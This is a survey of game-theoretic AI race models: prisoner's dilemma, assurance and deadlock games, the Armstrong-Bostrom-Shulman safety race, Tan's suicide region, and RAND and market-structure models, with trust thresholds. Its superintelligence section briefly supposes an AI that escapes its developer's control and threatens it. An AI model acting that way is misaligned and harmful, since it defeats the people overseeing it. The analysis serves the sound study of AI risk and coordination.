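# AI race models with repeated play, reputation, trust and verification

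## Race models and the basic games behind them

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which rival developers (firms or states) gain by being first to build a more capable system and can go faster by taking more risk. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use these models to work out when competition would lead developers to cut safety work that all of them would rather keep. Most of the models include two or more players who each choose between speed and safety, a prize for being ahead, and a disaster that may strike everyone, including a developer that took every precaution.

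Fudenberg and Koh (2026) combine these parts in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and its chance does not fall, and may rise, the further the leader's capability is above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, so each gains from being ahead.

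In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so the risk ends if both firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system too far ahead of safety stays dangerous even during a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

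The prize for being first is an assumption of race models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company entering a market late can benefit from the leader's research and from clearer regulation, and that these advantages can outweigh those of being first. When they do, companies have less reason to trade safety for speed. AI development may also be a continuous effort to stay ahead, with no finish line, which still rewards speed if the leaders are close together.

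### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the argument fits in a table with two firms, each of which either restrains itself or races. By convention, T (temptation) is the payoff from racing alone, R (reward) the payoff from mutual restraint, P (punishment) the payoff from mutual racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) the payoff from restraint alone. In this example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff.

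| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint.

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give this result and make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, because its payoff would be 5 instead of 3.

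Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain) before rejecting it. They represent that case with the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They find four assumptions behind this ordering: that such AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. If the second assumption is wrong and the winner cannot dominate the loser, the payoff from racing alone (T) falls and the payoff from restraint alone (S) rises.

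Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium when neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium here because a firm that switches to restraint drops from 1 to 0, but mutual restraint is not, because a firm that switches to racing rises from 3 to 5. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and a game can have several. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which one the friends will reach.

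### The assurance game

Now suppose T falls from 5 to 2 and the other numbers stay the same. The risk of disaster could cause this change, because a prize of 5 with a 60 percent chance of losing everything is worth 2 on average.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2), but still does better to race if B races (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both firms restrain and one where both race. Both firms prefer the first, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race. This is an assurance game (R > T and P > S), which some authors call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. All four payoffs determine how sure a firm must be that its rival will restrain before it does better to restrain too.

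In the model of Roussel and colleagues, whether two states race or pause depends on the cost of losing control of an AI system. When that cost is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. At intermediate costs, both outcomes can be stable, and there can also be an unequal outcome in which the leading state pauses while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

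### Deadlock

Swap P and R in the first table, so that T = 5, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock (T > P > R > S), racing is again each developer's best choice whatever the rival does, so both race. Both also prefer this outcome to mutual restraint, so there is no failed cooperation between them to repair. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Oye (1985) wrote that the word "cooperation" loses its meaning in such a case, and advised analysts who see a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to pursue a common interest. Deadlock may still be terrible for everyone else, whose losses are not included in these payoffs. The remedy would then have to change the developers' payoffs, for example through liability or regulation, because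 better communication between them would achieve nothing.

An observer cannot tell which of the three games two firms are playing just from seeing them race. The same difficulty arises with arms rivalries. *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?* (Lichbach, 1990) models them as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a deadlock and also as chicken. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides (T > R > S > P).

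Developers' public statements give some evidence about which game applies. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his reply, "I think so", and the agreement of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic: "I would prefer that." If they were sincere, both men prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race (R > P), which rules out deadlock. Their answers don't show whether either company would race against a rival that had already paused, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or pause too, as in an assurance game.

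The same race can become each of these games as its danger rises. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a race of nine rounds on average with a final prize of 100, which tied players split. The payoffs within one round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which make it a deadlock. But a player who races throughout and then wins or ties risks a setback that wipes out all earnings. Their formulas give the following expected totals for players who always race or always restrain. The experiment used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, so the rows for 30 and 95 percent are only illustrations.

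| Setback risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 95% | 6.1 | 59 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Restraint always best |

The boundaries lie at risks of about 13, 52 and 92 percent, and they hold only if each player must pick one course and keep to it. If a player can react to the other's moves, constant restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because an opponent can race for one round, then restrain itself and win by half a step at little risk.

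### Hazard and discounting

Models that unfold over time also use hazards and discounting. A hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. With a hazard of 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Discounting means giving less weight to later payoffs. A firm that discounts by 10 percent a year values 100 dollars due next year at 90 dollars today.

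According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash observed in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of a game ending after each round amounts to a discount rate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* combines discounting and hazard by giving profit at time t the weight e^(−rt − Λ), where r is the discount rate and Λ is the hazard accumulated by time t. A hazard that arises only from racing makes restraint more attractive, but one that persists whatever the players do can make restraint harder to sustain, because it shortens the time in which anyone could punish a cheat.

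In the same model, deadlock ends once the hazard from racing is high enough. Suppose two firms are both at the safety threshold, and profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, keeping pace with it yields 5 percent growth and no risk. Both firms then do better racing forever than pacing forever as long as the hazard, suitably averaged over the race, is below the 5 percentage points of growth they would give up by pacing. In general, the dividing line is (1 − g) × (α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed and α − β is the growth rate of profits when both race. This line compares payoffs and does not by itself determine whether pacing is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in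 between.

### Repetition, reputation, trust and verification

The tables describe rivals who choose once, know each other's payoffs, and cannot see what the other is doing. Four additions relax these assumptions. Repetition means that the same rivals choose many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices. For example, a player using the grim trigger strategy restrains itself until the rival defects, then races forever. Reputation is what others believe about a player because of its past conduct, when that belief affects how they treat it. These others may include customers or regulators who take no part in the race. Trust is the probability a player assigns to its rival being the kind that responds to restraint with restraint. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, whether a rival is currently keeping to agreed limits.

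People often confuse repeated play, reputation, trust and verification because they tend to occur together. Repeated dealings produce a record that shapes beliefs, and inspections add to it. Authors also use the terms differently. Askell and colleagues treat trust as the probability that the other side will cooperate, whatever its motives. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of counting cooperation itself as trust, since it leaves no way to ask whether trust causes cooperation. They define trust as reduced monitoring. After enough good behaviour, a player checks its partner only occasionally to save resources. More trust then means less verification, whereas under Askell and colleagues' definition, an inspection that finds no violations can increase trust.

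Perret and colleagues also note that theories of repeated games usually let players learn, without giving up any payoff, whether a partner cooperated. Models of repeated play therefore tend to assume some verification implicitly, since players cannot punish cheating they do not see. In the standard theory, reputation also requires that something about a player be hidden. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) falls outside that theory because it has no hidden type to infer. Trust in the model is a level that both players can see, and a player gives up payoff to raise it while it is low.

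Verification can be added to a race model without repeated play, reputation or trust. Suppose two firms each decide once whether to start a dangerous training run, and will never meet again. No outsider will learn what they did, and each knows the other's payoffs, so neither has to guess what kind of rival it faces. Firm A decides first, and sensors in A's data centre show B the decision before B makes its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, both firms still race. If A shows restraint, B races to get 5 instead of 3, and A, foreseeing this, races too. In the assurance game, with T = 2, B answers restraint with restraint and racing with racing. A therefore gets 3 from restraint and 1 from racing, so it chooses restraint. Verification removes the racing equilibrium, provided A expects B to act in its own interest on what it sees.

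So the same sensors are useless in one game and decisive in another. For each game, we should check whether each addition removes the racing equilibrium, adds a safe equilibrium beside it, or changes nothing.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the answer. Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but they can't establish that the assumptions fit real developers. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, though the volunteers play for small sums. The history of arms control concerns governments whose survival was at stake, but the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. The conduct of AI developers up to late 2026 is closest to the subject. That record is short, and much of it comes from the developers themselves.

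## One-shot models that predict unsafe racing

In a one-shot model, each developer chooses once and the race ends, so no developer can respond to a rival's choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this kind, which several later models extend. Each team in it decides how much safety to give up, rather than just whether to race.

### Capability, safety and enmity

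Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

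The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 builds a working AI 70 percent of the time and causes a disaster 30 percent of the time. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner finishes its system.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

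The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10 but nearly always does when they range from 0 to 0.1. In the second case, teams take almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model in three settings. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. Teams choose their safety levels at the same time in all three settings, so even with public information, a team knows how capable its rivals are but not how careful they are being.

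### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose team A is more capable than team B by a gap Δ, and A chooses the safety level s. B can overtake A by choosing a level just below s − Δ. B would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If B lets A win instead, B gets (1 − e)s. So B overtakes whenever

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The highest safety level at which A can still win is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least e. When the gap is smaller than e, B's safety level is Δ/e − Δ. The scores are then equal, and A wins the tie because it is more capable. Neither team gains by changing only its own safety level, because A would lose the race if it took more care, and B could win by taking less care only with a system so dangerous that it would be no better off.

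For example, if A's capability is 1.4, B's is 1, and enmity is 0.8, the capability gap is 0.4, so A's safety level is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and B's is 0.1. Both score 0.9, A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A's expected payoff is 0.5, and B's is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If both teams took full precautions, A would win and get 1, while B would get 0.2. Each would have twice as much as before. A would have no reason to break this arrangement, because no payoff is higher than 1. But B could choose a safety level just below 0.6, overtake A and get almost 0.6 instead of 0.2. Only the trailing team gains from racing alone (T > R), and the leader cuts its own safety to stay ahead.

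When enmity is below 1, the model also has riskier equilibria, in which B takes so few precautions that it would regret winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) removes these equilibria by adding luck to the contest between two states. It proves that the game with public information then has only one equilibrium, which approaches the one above as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

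### Why rivals, enmity and information raise the danger

In the example, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 lowers A's safety level from 0.5 to 0.4, because B now has more to gain by overtaking. At an enmity of 0.4, A can take full precautions. The gap matters as much as enmity. If the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.8, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 87.5 percent.

The next table shows the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities teams might have. The figures follow from the equilibrium safety levels that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

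| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The reason extra teams add danger is easiest to see in the setting with no information. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. The expected harm from the cut therefore falls as teams join, and the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. With public information, extra teams also make the race closer. When μ = 2, the average gap between the two most capable teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

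Private information is an exception, because adding teams can then lower the risk of disaster. Only teams with low capability take large risks, and they are less likely to win a crowded race. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has no reason to think a small cut in safety will be decisive. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks to catch up. Once they know everyone's capability, a strong team also takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. As μ grows, dangerous races become rare much faster with private information than with public information. This is because a dangerous race requires every team to be weak when information is private, but only requires the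 top two to be close when it is public. In the last row of the table, however, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, public information is safer than private information, because a team that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up.

All the teams lose from this competition. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for a team's average payoff before the team learns its capability. With two teams, public information, e = 1 and μ = 2, that payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both teams had to take full precautions.

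The table does not show that developers should hide their work. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can obstruct trust-building and so make agreements harder to reach. Their result also concerns only information about capability. The model does not cover inspections that reveal how careful a rival is being but keep its capability hidden.

### Races in which luck matters

The most capable team does not always finish first, so Emery-Xu and colleagues introduce decisiveness, which measures how reliably the higher scorer wins. A state with a lead of 0.4 wins 60 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98 percent of the time when it is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limiting case in which the team with the higher score always wins.

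Luck makes races safer, since a state has little reason to give up safety for a small and unreliable advantage. Luck also affects whether public information makes a race safer. When two states learn each other's capability, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In one example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness, or how reliably the more capable state wins, reaches about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.4 wins 92 percent of the time. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

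Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a field matures and developers learn what works. If so, openness about capabilities might help early in a race but do harm near its end. The AI industry falls between the settings they model, because developers release some systems and keep others internal. Fudenberg and Koh model this gap between internal and released systems as a delay before deployment.

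The same study considers races in which the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state then invests less in safety, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger. This variant seems closer to AI development, where several companies train and deploy powerful systems at once.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented that race. In the case of Sputnik, the first satellite, information intensified a race. Its launch later in 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.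 These cases show that both effects are plausible, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and a hurried satellite launch did not endanger the whole world.

### The suicide region

In the models above, danger limits racing somewhat, because Team B stops cutting precautions when the extra risk outweighs the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, which dates from December 2025, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the chance of disaster at any moment is the same whichever state deploys it.

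Let V be the value of a working system, p the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each state, I the leader's investment, and q the follower's share of the value. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − q)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: qpV − (1 − p)D

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves

(1 − 2q)pV − I.

The term (1 − p)D drops out because both states suffer the disaster. A state would rather lead than follow whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2q)p), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

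Suppose V = 100, p = 0.5, D = 200, I = 10 and q = 0. The leader expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and the follower expects −100. Leading is better by 40, even though both payoffs are negative. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, and leading is still better by 40.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which a state would rather lead than follow, even though leading has a negative expected payoff. In the example, it runs from V = 20 to V = 220. Doubling D raises the upper end to 420 and leaves the lower end at 20. Tan concludes from this that greater danger does not deter the race.

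*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates these payoffs and corrects the condition for the region to exist. Tan's printed condition depends on V, but neither end of the region does. The correct condition is D > Iq/((1 − 2q)(1 − p)), for any q below one half. If the winner takes everything (q = 0), the region exists whenever a disaster is possible and would cause any loss.

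Kapelko proposes a regulator that would arrange cooperation between developers and charge a fee to fund safety research. Enough research would raise p until the suicide region closed. The developers would still have a reason to deploy first, but deployment would no longer have a negative expected value. The plan depends on funding research that does not speed up the race.

The cancellation requires the two states to be equally safe. If a state thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40 percent chance, D adds 0.1 × 200 = 20 to the advantage of leading. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival was the safer developer would have a reason to let the rival lead.

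### Whether the states could both wait

Tan's subtraction compares leading with following, and in both cases somebody deploys the system. In this model the states cannot jointly decide to wait, because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given once the race is underway. Tan contrasts this model with a RAND Corporation model of the decision to start racing, in which mutual restraint can be stable.

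Now suppose each state in the example can choose whether to race or wait. If both wait, no disaster occurs and each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, and its average payoff is −80.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −60 |
| **A races** | −60, −100 | −80, −80 |

This is an assurance game, with R = 0, T = −60, P = −80 and S = −100. The game has this form throughout the suicide region, as long as joint waiting is worth 0. Leading there is worse than joint waiting, because its payoff is negative by definition, but still better than following.

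The damage from a disaster, D, now matters because it reduces the payoff from racing alone but not the payoff when both states wait. In the example, a state does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to wait. If D doubles, this threshold falls to 11 percent. Tan predicts that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. Once joint waiting is possible, though, such a disaster could slow the race by convincing both states that D is larger than they had thought.

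Tan considers voluntary pauses unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In an assurance game, though, an agreement can succeed without changing the payoffs, by changing what each side expects the other to do. Tan's conclusion still holds if a state is certain that its rival will race, in which case the state should race too.

Pauses face a more serious difficulty when they have to end, because they could unravel backward from that point. In Tan's model, p rises with the time spent on safety research. Once p passes 0.7 in the example, leading has a positive payoff, and a state would rather deploy than wait forever. Its rival can foresee this and has a reason to deploy slightly earlier, which gives the first state a reason to deploy earlier still.

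Sharing the prize would weaken this incentive. At p = 0.5, the advantage of leading disappears if the follower receives 40 percent of the value. Tan also proposes a penalty that only the leader would pay, since a cost that falls on only one side does not cancel out. The penalty would have to be twice D to delay deployment until it benefits the two states combined. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much as collateral.

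### Market structure

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When an industry's resources are spread over more firms in the model, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the winning system is more likely to cause a disaster.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected payoff to a firm from reaching artificial general intelligence turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is close to Tan's suicide region, but it depends on how many firms compete.

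Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it increases the danger only when the number of firms is above the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources can improve safety, because firms spend part of them on precautions. Limits on computing power might therefore backfire in a concentrated industry.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each incentive contributes. Three labs each choose a share of their computing power for capability research, which stays fixed from the arrival of AI that automates machine learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario, so the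 results depend on that scenario and do not forecast the real risk.

Labs depart from the common rule because each wants to win the prize and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent. The shared danger does not cancel out completely in this model, because a lab that slows down reduces the total risk.

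The two studies differ on what one firm could achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slower can lead rivals to slow down too, and can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Both results assume that the firm can bind itself to a promise, but a one-shot model does not explain how.

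Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, since no lab would then be ahead. Public information had the opposite effect in some of the earlier models, where a trailing team could see how close it was to the leader.

Competition can also slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may deploy too early to gain an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Race models that give all the benefits to the first developer rule out this reason to wait.

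### Later rounds, observation and motives

In the numerical case with two teams, B could raise its payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.6 by breaking an arrangement of full safety. B faces no penalty afterwards, because there is no later race in which A could refuse to cooperate.

Team A also cannot see team B cut its precautions in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other. But teams that could observe and respond to each other's cuts could also match each other's restraint, and a model with a single simultaneous choice cannot represent that strategy.

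The teams also have no doubt about each other's motives, because enmity is the same for all of them and they all know it. A team may be unsure how capable its rival is, but it never wonders whether the rival would keep a promise. Tan's states may distrust each other's competence, but each assumes the other will race.

The modellers knew of some of these gaps. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities and a gradual process as possible refinements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues defer the study of agreements in which states respond to each other's behaviour. Economists already had some of the necessary tools. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, models from the 1980s let firms observe and respond to their rivals' progress, but the research in those races carried no shared risk of disaster.

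## When the race is a coordination problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma

Tan's race turned into an assurance game once both states could choose to wait. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task) is also an assurance game for any state with a good reason to enter it. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of racing, without endorsing them, and try to show that they count against racing.

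### From the case for racing to the case against it

One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. For that, the leap in capability would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and come too suddenly for rivals to keep up or interfere. The other assumption is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. The first is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project succeeds. The rival might hold back if it did not grasp the stakes, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to race against it. It might also hold back if it did not notice the project, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. Finally, it might hold back if it expected to win the race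 itself, but then it must be close, which leaves the leader no time for extra safety work.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control, and a sudden leap in capability leaves little time to develop new ways to control it. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American project might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

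Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would rather show restraint than race if its rival also shows restraint (R > T). If the rival races, the state would still race too (P > S), because being at a rival's mercy is the worst outcome. Their illustrative payoffs are T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0.

R exceeds T only if the dangers are large for a state that races alone, and this part of the argument is less secure. A rival that isn't racing could still attack, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the racing state's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Loss of control is probably a smaller danger for a lone racer than for two close competitors, because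 no one is forcing it to hurry. And a leader who would personally control the system might see the concentration of power as a gain. The two assumptions make R > T plausible but do not prove it, especially as Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

### The trust threshold

Even in an assurance game, a state should restrain itself only if it trusts its rival enough. Let p be the probability that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint pays if

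pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what restraint gains when the rival also restrains itself, and the right side is what restraint loses when the rival races, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs it is 1/(1 + 8), or about 11 percent, which is why they think even imperfect verification could support an agreement.

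In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust makes restraint the better choice. R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so the second inequality fails for every p from 0 to 1. If T = 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing beats restraint by 1 when the rival is certain to race and by 2 when the rival is certain to hold back. More trust makes racing more attractive in this example, because the firm expects to exploit a rival that holds back.

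Cooperation in an assurance game can also require a great deal of trust, as one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. The United States thinks China is 20 percent likely to build superintelligence if it holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and holding back a 20 percent chance, so the United States builds.

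If the worst outcome is worth 0 and any other outcome 1, then R = 1, T = P = 0.9 and S = 0. This is an assurance game in which restraint is the better choice only for a side that is more than 90 percent sure the other will also show restraint. The United States is 80 percent sure of China's restraint, so it does better by racing.

### How the cost of disaster changes the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, models two countries' choice between normal and accelerated development. The country that finishes first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both face an expected loss c from disasters.

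Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by G = (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than c and an assurance game if G is smaller. In the assurance game, the trust threshold simplifies to G/c. The next table uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so G = 2.

| Cost of disaster (c) | T | R | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | No level is enough |
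| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | −2 | −4 | 25% |
| 20 | −12 | 6 | −14 | −16 | 10% |

Doubling the harm halves the trust needed, but the racing equilibrium remains however great the harm is. One accelerating country causes all of the harm, so its rival would prevent none of it by holding back. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time to a race model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

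The RAND model also shows when the reply to Katzke and Futerman succeeds. A state can bring back the prisoner's dilemma by discounting the danger, which lowers c, or by expecting a decisive advantage, which widens the gap between A and B. If the gap grows from 8 to 100, for instance, G rises to 25, and even a cost of 20 no longer makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Assuming a decisive advantage therefore supports both sides of the argument, because it raises both the value of winning and the damage from losing control.

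Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to underrate the danger of superintelligence, because nobody has experienced it and it is easy to dismiss as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a government that dismisses superintelligence has no reason to race towards it. But a government might believe that superintelligence would bring a military advantage and still dismiss warnings about loss of control. It would then have a reason to race without the fear that should restrain it.

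### How likely disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to two opponents of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. Hunter Ash, a commentator, argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons and hold them for retaliation without using them, but that deterrence fails for AI because a country that refrains from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

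In the essay's model, winning safely is worth W, a disaster costs D, and nothing changes if neither side builds. With a chance q of disaster, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium, when

q > W/(W + D).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is a 50 percent chance of disaster, close to Ash's figure. If a disaster is 9 times as bad, the line is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, have each put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. A reader replied that superintelligence might let individual leaders live far longer, which would make W larger for them than in a calculation based on national interests.

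Just above the dividing line, however, a state needs almost complete trust in its rival. Suppose a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. The trust threshold is then 100 percent when q is 10 percent, and falls to 44 percent when q is 20 percent.

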